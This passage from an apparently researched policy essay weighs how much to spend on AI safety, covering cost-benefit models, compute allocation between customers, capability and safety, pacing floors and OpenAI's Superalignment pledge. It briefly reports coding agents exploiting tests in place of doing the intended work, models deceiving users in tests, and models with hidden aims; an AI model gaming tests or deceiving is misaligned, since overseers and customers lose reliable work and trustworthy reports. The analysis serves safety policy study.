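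In the last row of the table, Jones adds a single future generation, the same size as the present one, whose members each have twice as much to lose as a person alive today. This generation is a tiny part of the future Bostrom had in mind, but including it raises the corrected answer from zero to about 5% of GDP. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and only a little about those who come next, could therefore support a large safety budget even at a 1% risk.

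The rough formula needs the same correction. In dollars, 0.01 × 1% × $10 million is $1,000 per person, a one-time payment equal to 1.8% of one year's consumption. For 330 million Americans, that is $330 billion, or $33 billion a year if they spread it over a decade. The annual amount is about 0.1% of GDP instead of 1.8%.

The formula still supports some spending where the corrected baseline supports none, because it assumes better returns on a small budget. The amount worth spending therefore depends almost entirely on how much risk the first few billion dollars can remove.

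### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones took the idea for the paper from the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up. The 0.3% of Americans who died did so despite the lost output, so that percentage doesn't measure how many deaths the sacrifice prevented. An earlier model by Jones and two colleagues suggested that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44% of them.

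In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that Covid clearly caused individual deaths and the costs of responding were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what an investment in safety would consist of. People who stayed at home during Covid also immediately lowered their own risk of infection. Someone who pays for alignment research protects everybody else about as much as themselves, so each person has a reason to let others pay.

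Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP on mitigating and preventing it, although its dangers are more predictable than those of AI. This is a useful guide to what a rich democracy will pay to avoid a long-term threat, but it doesn't show what anyone should pay for AI safety.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for more prevention without using Jones's model. They apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they include nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. From published estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly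 ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their estimate of its value is cautious at each step:

- In a catastrophe of this size, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The package therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
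- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

The package is worth its cost even if we count only the benefits to Americans alive today. The benefits are over 20 times the cost if the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, and if we use less cautious values for a life and the discount rate.

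The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which rests on judgement rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. It probably would prevent that many.

Their result also supports less spending on AI than it seems to. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they itemize. On their figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it had one chance in 65,000 of preventing a global catastrophe. It is hard to believe that competent alignment research would do worse than that. But the calculation supports spending $1 billion a year, far less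 than 1% of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley mainly criticize the longtermist argument for prevention, which holds that the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They object that governments that accepted this argument would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in existential risk. Governments might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, they would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of cures. A government that adopted such policies would lose most of its voters.

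A policy based on cost-benefit analysis would cost citizens little more than they would pay for their own safety, so a democracy could sustain it. Shulman and Thornley argue that it would also reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist policy. That is plausible where cheap measures provide most of the reduction in risk, as vaccines and better laboratory safety might. It is less plausible for AI if a safe transition requires a long delay. No electorate would accept a delay of even fifty years, although on Bostrom's impersonal calculation, a reduction in existential risk of one percentage point could justify waiting millions of years.

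A democratic government therefore can't make a good transition its only goal, whatever moral philosophy its ministers hold. Private donors don't face the same limit. Shulman and Thornley also allow that people who care about distant generations can try to persuade others, and that governments can fund projects such as refuges for rebuilding civilization once enough voters are willing to pay.

### What would the money buy?

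In the slides, Lashkari writes two question marks over Jones's value of 0.01 for the effectiveness of spending. Jones chose that value because it seemed plausible, and he ends his own slides by asking which strategies would work.

We can at least calculate how effective the spending would need to be. If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $33 trillion to 330 million Americans. Jones says $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. That spending would be worth it if it lowered the risk by at least 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 33,000 of preventing extinction. His baseline curve implies a reduction of about 0.001 points, so the first $100 billion would have to work about three times as well as he assumes.

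This could easily be true. The curve doesn't include any especially cheap projects at the start, though a young field usually has some. The required return would also be lower if other countries shared the cost. But existing donors may already have funded the best projects, and there may be some risk that no research people know how to do would reduce.

There is little direct evidence on the returns to safety spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when AI companies move computing power from customers to safety early on. In the model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous world. If returns were anywhere near that good, almost any affordable budget would be worthwhile. But these numbers depend on how Gan calibrated the model, and nobody has observed a catastrophe rate that fell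 as safety budgets grew.

Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how often a model deceives its users in a test. Converting these results into percentage points of extinction risk requires further assumptions, and people who disagree about the danger will usually disagree about those assumptions too.

A large budget would also need people to spend it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments that FAR.AI, an alignment research group, obtained in 2025 for what it called a significant expansion. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, enough for ten thousand such expansions. The field doesn't have that many experienced research leaders. If the money arrived all at once, much of it would probably go to weak projects or to capability research relabeled as alignment research.

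The field has grown very quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that total spending in 2017 was about $9 million, less than a third of FAR.AI's current commitments. This growth shows that the field can absorb more money over several years, though not that each dollar achieves as much as before.

Computing power might ease the shortage of researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on an open-ended safety problem. If such agents can do a large part of alignment research, more funding could produce more of it without a matching increase in staff. People would still have to choose the problems and check the answers, and checking is hardest when the agents might themselves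 have the fault they are looking for.

Automated research would also change when the money is best spent. Jones's model spreads spending evenly over the decade, but a budget that grew as AI agents improved would avoid paying for work that later agents could do better. Waiting too long would be dangerous, though, because the same agents would also speed up capability research.

Besides funding alignment research, people could try to lower the risk by slowing AI down. That would count as spending in the same sense as the 4% of GDP in the Covid comparison, which was mostly output that nobody produced. If AI adds one percentage point to economic growth each year, a one-year delay would leave output about 1% lower in every later year. Jones mentions slowing down as one possible strategy, and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research as another.

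The shortage of researchers therefore limits the research budget, but not the total sacrifice that might be worth making. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Spending money on safety leaves most near-term benefits in place, but delaying AI takes them away directly, so a delay would need to lower the risk enough to make up for that loss.

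### What people spend now

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that lists eleven funders, has the broadest recent estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in expected grants for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

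These totals cover AI safety broadly, including policy work and training for new researchers, so spending on alignment research alone is lower. They could also be too high or too low. The estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 uses two funds' public grants and leaves out any private ones. The totals count some money twice, because one funder on the list gives to another. The OpenAI Foundation is listed at $250 million for 2026, but its AI resilience programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

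*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025 and found that about 86% of the fund's roughly $34 million, or about $29 million, went to AI. The bulletin's figure is $35 million for the same number of grants, so it probably includes some money for other causes.

Government spending is harder to add up, and the known grants are small. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million from the US National Science Foundation for AI safety research. Canada joined the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, by supporting four projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Neither figure includes the cost of running government institutes that test models.

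Companies may spend more than governments and philanthropists, but they rarely publish amounts in money. The best clue is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). A chart in *R&D World* puts the company's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of the year. If safety took the same 6% of that spending, that would be nearly $600 million in six months, or about $1.2 billion a year.

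This estimate is very rough. One week may not be typical, safety teams may need more staff and fewer processors than other teams, and Anthropic decided for itself what to count as safety. Applying the 6% to Anthropic's total computing bill would be even less reliable, because that bill includes the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, puts the bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

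| Amount | What it counts | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | AI safety grants by listed funders | about $0.55 billion |
| Philanthropy, 2026 | Expected grants, including policy and training | about $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Safety research, if it takes 6% of research spending | about $1.2 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | US programme for AI safety and governance | up to $1 billion |
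| Jones's rough formula, corrected | US spending on AI existential risk | about $33 billion |
| Jones's 1% of GDP | US spending on AI existential risk | over $310 billion |

Philanthropists alone now expect to spend more on AI than Shulman and Thornley allowed for, so Shulman and Thornley's costing can't be used to argue that today's budgets are too small. Their method would still support spending more if the next projects were good enough. In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The corrected formula supports this view, since it gives $33 billion. Even if OpenAI and Google each spent as much as Anthropic, the companies and philanthropists together would spend only about $5.4 billion, a sixth of that amount.

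The comparison with $310 billion is much weaker. It holds only if the risk is well above 1%, if we give some weight to future people, or if safety spending has returns that nobody has yet demonstrated. Increasing the budget several-fold over the next few years, and spending part of it on finding out which research lowers the risk, would be easier to defend than an immediate jump to 1% of GDP.

Jones suggests that a tax on the processors used for AI could pay for safety research. In discussing the paper, Lashkari put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so a 10% tax on all of that investment would raise around $31 billion a year, close to the corrected formula's figure. The tax would make AI services somewhat more expensive and slow capability research somewhat. People with only the near-term goal would see both effects as drawbacks, while those with the transition goal might welcome slower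 capability research.

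## Dividing computing power between customers, capability and safety

A larger safety budget would have to buy computing power as well as researchers' time, and the leading companies have no spare computing power. If a company with 100,000 processors moves 5,000 of them to safety research, it has 5,000 fewer for customers and capability research.

Ordering more processors doesn't end the conflict, since most take years to arrive and will have several possible uses when they do. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. Gan's November 2026 model is about how to divide such a pool.

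### Gan's model

Gan imagines a regulator who decides how one AI company uses its chips. At "full speed", capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the company's computing power doubles every six months.

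In Gan's model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan divides the risk into two kinds, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. State risk builds up every month that an AI model is in use, while what Gan calls step risk comes from training each stronger model. The total step risk is the same at any speed of development.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of risk. If *F* is the level of capability and *Ḟ* is the speed at which it rises, the monthly probability of catastrophe is roughly

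[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*Ḟ*] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>,

where *h* is the state risk and *k* the step risk. With 5% of the chips, safety researchers learn enough to halve the danger at any given level of capability about every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers can study models that are already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

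Customers have diminishing returns too. The value of their services rises with the square root of their computing power, so taking away 22% of their chips reduces that value by about 11.5%. In the main version of the model, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of 18 months of service, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the company. Within those limits, the regulator makes catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The model therefore treats the near-term goal as a limit on customers' losses from safety work, and the transition goal as the thing to maximize.

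### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

Suppose safety research needs one more percentage point of the company's computing power. The company could take it from customers, who would then have fewer chips for the whole 18 months, though every new capability would still arrive on time. If the company took it from capability research instead, customers would keep their chips and the period would end about three days later.

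The delay gives safety researchers slightly longer to learn before each dangerous step. It also prolongs the state risk, but in Gan's main scenario the extra learning matters more. A point taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

Customers lose something from the delay as well. They get each better model later, and they wait longer for the end of the period, when capability research no longer needs its half of the chips. If customers can use all of those chips at once, their share jumps to 95%, and finishing late is expensive. If they can't use any of them, perhaps because the company built its data centres for training, their share is only 45% and finishing late costs them much less. Gan compares how much danger each source removes per unit of lost service:

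| Customers' share after the period ends | Chips taken from customers | Chips taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers should give up computing power in the first case, and capability research should contribute some in the second. Gan shows that taking computing power from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers when finishing would raise the value of customers' services by less than 34.3%. Customers have already given up some chips at this point and hold 35.2% of them. Because value rises with the square root of computing power, the break-even share is 0.352 × 1.343², or 63.5%.

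Changing the assumptions moves this threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main version | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of the chips | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated chips | 116% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of the value instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| The period lasts 36 months at full speed | 60.9% |

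Customers can have at most 95% of computing power, because safety research keeps its 5%. If the threshold is above 95%, taking computing power from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever happens afterwards. The threshold is high when capability research has a large share, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. It is also high when safety researchers learn mainly from the passage of time, or when customers have already lost so much that losing each further chip hurts them badly.

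The square root in the value of services is one of the more doubtful assumptions. Gan cites estimates that a 1% rise in price reduces short-run demand for AI output by just over 1%. Under standard assumptions about pricing, these estimates imply that customers' returns diminish so quickly that the threshold would be far above 100%. Demand may respond more in the long run, but the estimates suggest that the main version takes computing power from customers too readily.

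### Where the chips go now

Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's spending on computing power in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's computing bill for that half-year at $8.9 billion.

That leaves at least 73% for everything else. In Gan's model, the chips should come from capability research whenever its share is above 64%. But the 73% also includes free users, safety work and the company's own use of its models. If those took more than about nine points, capability research would be below 64%. Companies' allocations also change quickly. Estimates Gan collects put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024, but only about half in 2025.

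Safety research gets much less computing power. Anthropic estimated that it used 6% of research computing power in one week in July, or roughly 4% of all the company's computing power, close to the 5% in Gan's model. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of research computing power that week, twice as much as safety. Anthropic cautions that safety's share doesn't measure the whole effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic first published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also says it would expect its numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on pacing.

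Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy because it values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn. If so, people with the near-term goal could ask for some of those chips to serve customers who want more today, and people with the transition goal could ask for the same chips for safety research. The near-term goal also gives a reason to keep the chips in capability research, since customers eventually get better models. In Gan's model, the quality of a chip's output rises tenfold over the 18 months.

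### Why safety work should come early

If the regulator gives safety research a steady 14.8% of the chips, taking the extra chips from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51% without taking more from customers. In this plan, safety research starts with over a third of the chips and returns to 5% once capability has risen halfway. A simpler plan, which gives safety research about a quarter of the chips for roughly the first year and 5% after that, lowers the probability to 52%.

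Knowledge gained early is worth more because it reduces all the danger still to come. Three-quarters of the danger in the model falls in the second half of the rise in capability. Under Gan's equations, AI speeds up research so much that this half takes only the last three months. Customers also lose less if they give up chips early, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

This need not conflict with Amodei's argument that studying weak models teaches researchers little, because Amodei was comparing today's models with those of 2023, whereas Gan's period starts with models that can already automate software engineering. Gan calculates that raising safety research's share relative to customers' share would make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months. That could happen if AI agents took over much of the research.

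Gan also assumes that how fast safety researchers learn depends on their share of the company's chips rather than the number. Researchers with 5% of the computing power therefore learn no faster at the end of the period than at the start, even though they have eight times as much of it. If the extra chips did help, the case for starting early would be weaker, though the other reasons would remain.

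### Can a company afford to serve fewer customers?

Gan's model contains no prices or revenue, and the company's computing power grows however little it sells. Real companies have to pay for computing power, which cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The simpler plan would cut customers' share of the chips from 45% to 24% for the first year. If revenue fell by the same proportion, it would no longer cover a computing bill of that size.

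Revenue might fall much less if every company made the same cut. If demand is as responsive to price as the estimates suggest, prices would rise almost enough to make up for the lost sales. A company acting alone would probably lose customers to competitors instead. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are fixed while its customers can leave at any time.

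Anthropic could cover a shortfall for a while, since it has $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This might allow the directors to give up some revenue for safety, but it doesn't oblige them to reserve any particular share of chips for it. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't limit the pace of its development unilaterally, and that its core business plan depends on AI that improves AI. A company with that plan would take chips from its customers before taking them from capability research.

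### What the risk figures depend on

The fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in Gan's less dangerous version, comes from a scenario and is not a forecast. Changing the starting risk doesn't change who should give up the chips, but other assumptions affect the size of the fall.

The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. The group offered the figure as an example and said they were highly uncertain. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. That figure also came from the group, but they gave it for a system of strict risk limits, not a pause. The early plan would leave the risk at 58% if the pause lowered it only to 50%, and at 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%.

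Gan also assumes that the danger ends at the end of the 18 months, perhaps because highly capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If AI instead remained as dangerous as it was then, the risk would stay above 99% even with the steady 14.5% safety share that Gan tests for this case.

Gan's plan still gives up far less near-term benefit than Policy B for each point it adds to the odds of a good transition. Policy B delayed the benefits by two years to improve the odds by five points. Gan's plan improves them by 24 points, or 11 in the less dangerous version, and gives up about two months' worth of services. It would still compare much better than Policy B if the true gain were a tenth as large.

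### Floors for customers and safety

In August 2026, about a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety. Under its main version, each leading company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers. At least 25% would have to go to safety research that the company publishes or to outside nonprofits that work on safety, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

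The group requires publication because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Much of the work is both, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator. Under this rule, a company that used its safety chips for capability research would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work.

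Having to publish everything could also make the safety research worse. Companies might keep their newest code and algorithms out of the experiments, and tests on older systems may miss the problems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The safety floor would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. The government would raise it to 25% once the rules worked.

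The minimum share of computing power reserved for customers also has loopholes. An outside firm could use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back to the company, or the company could train on its customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices and rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations.

Gan doesn't test these floors, but the equations in the paper give a rough idea of their effect. The first two rows of this table are Gan's results, and the others are new calculations from the same main scenario:

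| Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 5% | 75% | month 18 |
| 35% | 50% | 15% | 58% | month 18 |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 66% | month 22 |
| 45% | 25% | 30% | 29% | month 22 |
| 70% | 5% | 25% | 19% | month 28 |

The last row shows the floors. It includes the group's assumption that the safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of the chips would.

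The floors reduce the risk much more than Gan's plan does, but customers also lose more. If the value of customers' services over the first 18 months at full speed is set at 100, it would be about 93 with the floors, because the extra chips almost make up for the weaker models. The larger loss comes in the next ten months. At full speed, customers would by then have the finished models and nearly all the chips, and their services would be worth about 360, compared with about 180 with the floors.

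Those figures leave out the chance that a catastrophe ends the services. If full speed carried a 75% risk of catastrophe, customers could expect less than 200 over the 28 months, compared with more than 220 under the floors, so someone who cared only about near-term benefits should prefer the floors. If the risk were 25%, customers could expect more at full speed, and the two goals would conflict. In this scenario, people with the near-term goal need to know how dangerous AI is to decide whether they want to slow it down.

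The group itself doesn't consider fixed shares ideal, because they slow development most while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when models are more dangerous and can do more of the alignment research. The group would eventually prefer a limit on risk, such as 1% per company per month, as estimated by outside experts. That limit would take longer to prepare, and a hostile government could more easily use it to punish a company it disliked.

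It also estimates that China would take only about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so American floors could not last long without an international agreement. The group drew up the proposals in about a week. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now, but all support a trial of more moderate measures.

### Moving chips only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which published Fist and Khan's proposals, does not fix shares of computing power in advance. In its August 2026 plan, IFP asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines for AI that improves very quickly, including thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider the shift in computing power that Fist and Khan describe, towards wider use of existing AI or towards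 safety.

IFP says that current automation doesn't justify such a step yet. It wants policies that would have few downsides if the danger never appeared, and guidelines that keep AI companies commercially viable. A "paced" industry could still improve its models much faster than today's industry does. This makes the plan easier to accept for people with the near-term goal, who would lose little unless the danger became clear.

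Relying on waiting is risky because, as the AI Futures Project points out, companies may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that AI has passed an earlier one. Guidelines written in advance would shorten the debate, but officials would still have to detect the danger and act within months. Floors avoid this problem, but they slow development even if the danger turns out to be small.

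The risk also depends on how companies use the chips freed from capability research. In both the third and fourth rows of the table, capability research's share falls by half. Giving the freed chips to customers lowers the risk from 75% to 66%, while giving them to safety research lowers it to 29%. IFP would accept either use, and most companies would presumably choose customers, because customers pay. If the aim is to improve the odds of a good transition, the guidelines should reserve some of the chips for safety research.

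A low minimum share of computing power for safety research might suit both groups as a first step. Anthropic already uses about 4% of its computing power this way, so a 5% minimum would require only a small increase, although the company would have to publish more of the work.

### What became of OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise to give safety research a fixed share of computing power. In July 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

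The team lasted less than a year. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that its share never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, as Quartz reported at the time. A later investigation by the *New Yorker*, which Tech Brew summarized in 2026, put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

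OpenAI has said it still upholds the commitment. It may be counting safety work by other teams, but the original announcement tied the 20% to the new team's effort. The reports of broken promises rely largely on unnamed sources, though they agree with each other.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it had later. Josh You of Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on computing power roughly triples each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, that fifth would be about 2% of the total after two years and less than 1% after three. A lasting commitment has to be a share of current computing power, as the AI Futures Project's floors are.

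Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked for more in 2024, in a paper in the journal *Science* that Gan cites. They wanted at least a third of research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. With Gan's full-speed division of the chips, a third of all research would be about 18% of the company's computing power. The various figures use different bases:

| Pledge, demand or estimate | Share for safety | Share of what |
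|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023 |
| OpenAI's team, as reported later | 1–2% | The company's computing power |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | at least 33% | Research and development budgets, including ethical use |
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | about 6% | Research computing power |
| AI Futures Project's floor | 25%, starting at about 5% | All computing power |
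| Gan's steady plan | about 15% | All computing power |

### Checking the shares

Nobody outside OpenAI could check its pledge, and current commitments have a similar weakness. Gan notes that the accord Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 sets no amount of computing power for safety research. Anthropic says it plans its computing power as a whole rather than task by task, and it based its 6% estimate on best-effort labels, so an auditor would need better records.

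In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every task and the processor-hours it uses, then publish the totals. In their example, capability research takes 66% of the chips without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20% and customers get 51%. They concede that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%.

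If that means 6% of a company's computing power, it is more than Anthropic now uses for safety research and more than the AI Futures Project's floors would leave for capability research. A company limited to 5% for capability research could then double it without the auditors noticing. A limit of 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow development less but be easier to enforce.

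## Alignment work that sells and alignment work that does not

Reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety research leaves open what the researchers do with it. Companies would pay for some alignment research even if no rule required it and nobody there thought about the long term, because customers want the results. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, avoid expensive mistakes and work for hours without supervision. The bank wouldn't notice any benefit from other alignment research, such as checking whether a model has hidden aims. The near-term goal is a good reason to fund the work that improves products, but people who want a good transition also have to ask who will pay for the rest.

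### Training on human feedback

The best-known example of alignment research that sold is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text on web pages, so it often continued an instruction instead of following it. When someone asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories.

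Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team changed this:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a separate "reward model", which predicts the answer that people will prefer.
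3. GPT-3 then answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI made InstructGPT by giving GPT-3 extra training, and many of the prompts came from its customers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to the full GPT-3. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment at that point than training larger models.

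At first, the method made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to use more capable, unaligned models. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step removed most of the loss.

InstructGPT followed its users' instructions, but that didn't make it safe. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more toxic text when told to be toxic. Its training also reflected the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who instructed them and OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

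Developers have since added other methods. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, mentions feedback from AI models in place of human ratings, training against deliberate attacks, and new ways of reducing the alignment tax. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This helps with the long tasks customers now want, but it rewards code that passes the tests even if it doesn't do what the customer needs. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents exploited the tests instead of doing the intended work. Companies have a commercial reason to fix this, at least where customers notice that the software doesn't work and complain.

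### Who pays for a chatbot's mistakes?

Tsoy, a researcher at the INSAIT institute in Sofia, examines how strong this commercial reason is. In the October 2026 model, one AI provider serves several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the provider's AI for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly.

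The provider and the agencies can both reduce these accidents by paying for safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's training on its own data helps only that agency. The provider decides how much to invest, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then choose their own investments and compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

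*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *k* is the agency's safety data and *n* is the provider's, including a small amount for the safety the model starts with. The cost *a* would remain even with perfect training, and *b* measures how much the preventable accidents cost. A higher *β* means that accidents fall faster as data accumulates. Because *ρ* is below 1, the provider's general data helps less than data from the agency's own business.

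Competition gives the agencies a strong reason to invest. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It counts all of this as a gain, although part of it is the rivals' loss. In Tsoy's equations, lower costs are worth

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

times as much to the agency as to the industry, where *m* is the number of firms and *γ* measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five firms and a *γ* of 0.5, this is 2.3 times. The agencies therefore invest more than would maximize their combined profits. In this example they still invest slightly less than would be best if we also count the gains to their customers.

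Adding rivals doesn't always increase safety, because competition also reduces how much each agency sells and earns. If *β* is 1, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety level each one aims for by about 17%.

The provider's problem is that it has already paid for its safety training when it negotiates the fees, and each agency will pay for only part of what the training is worth. Suppose that the agencies pay flat fees, the provider gets half of the gain in each negotiation, and *ρ* is 0.5. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each bargains alone. Having many clients gives the provider more reason to invest in training, since one round serves them all.

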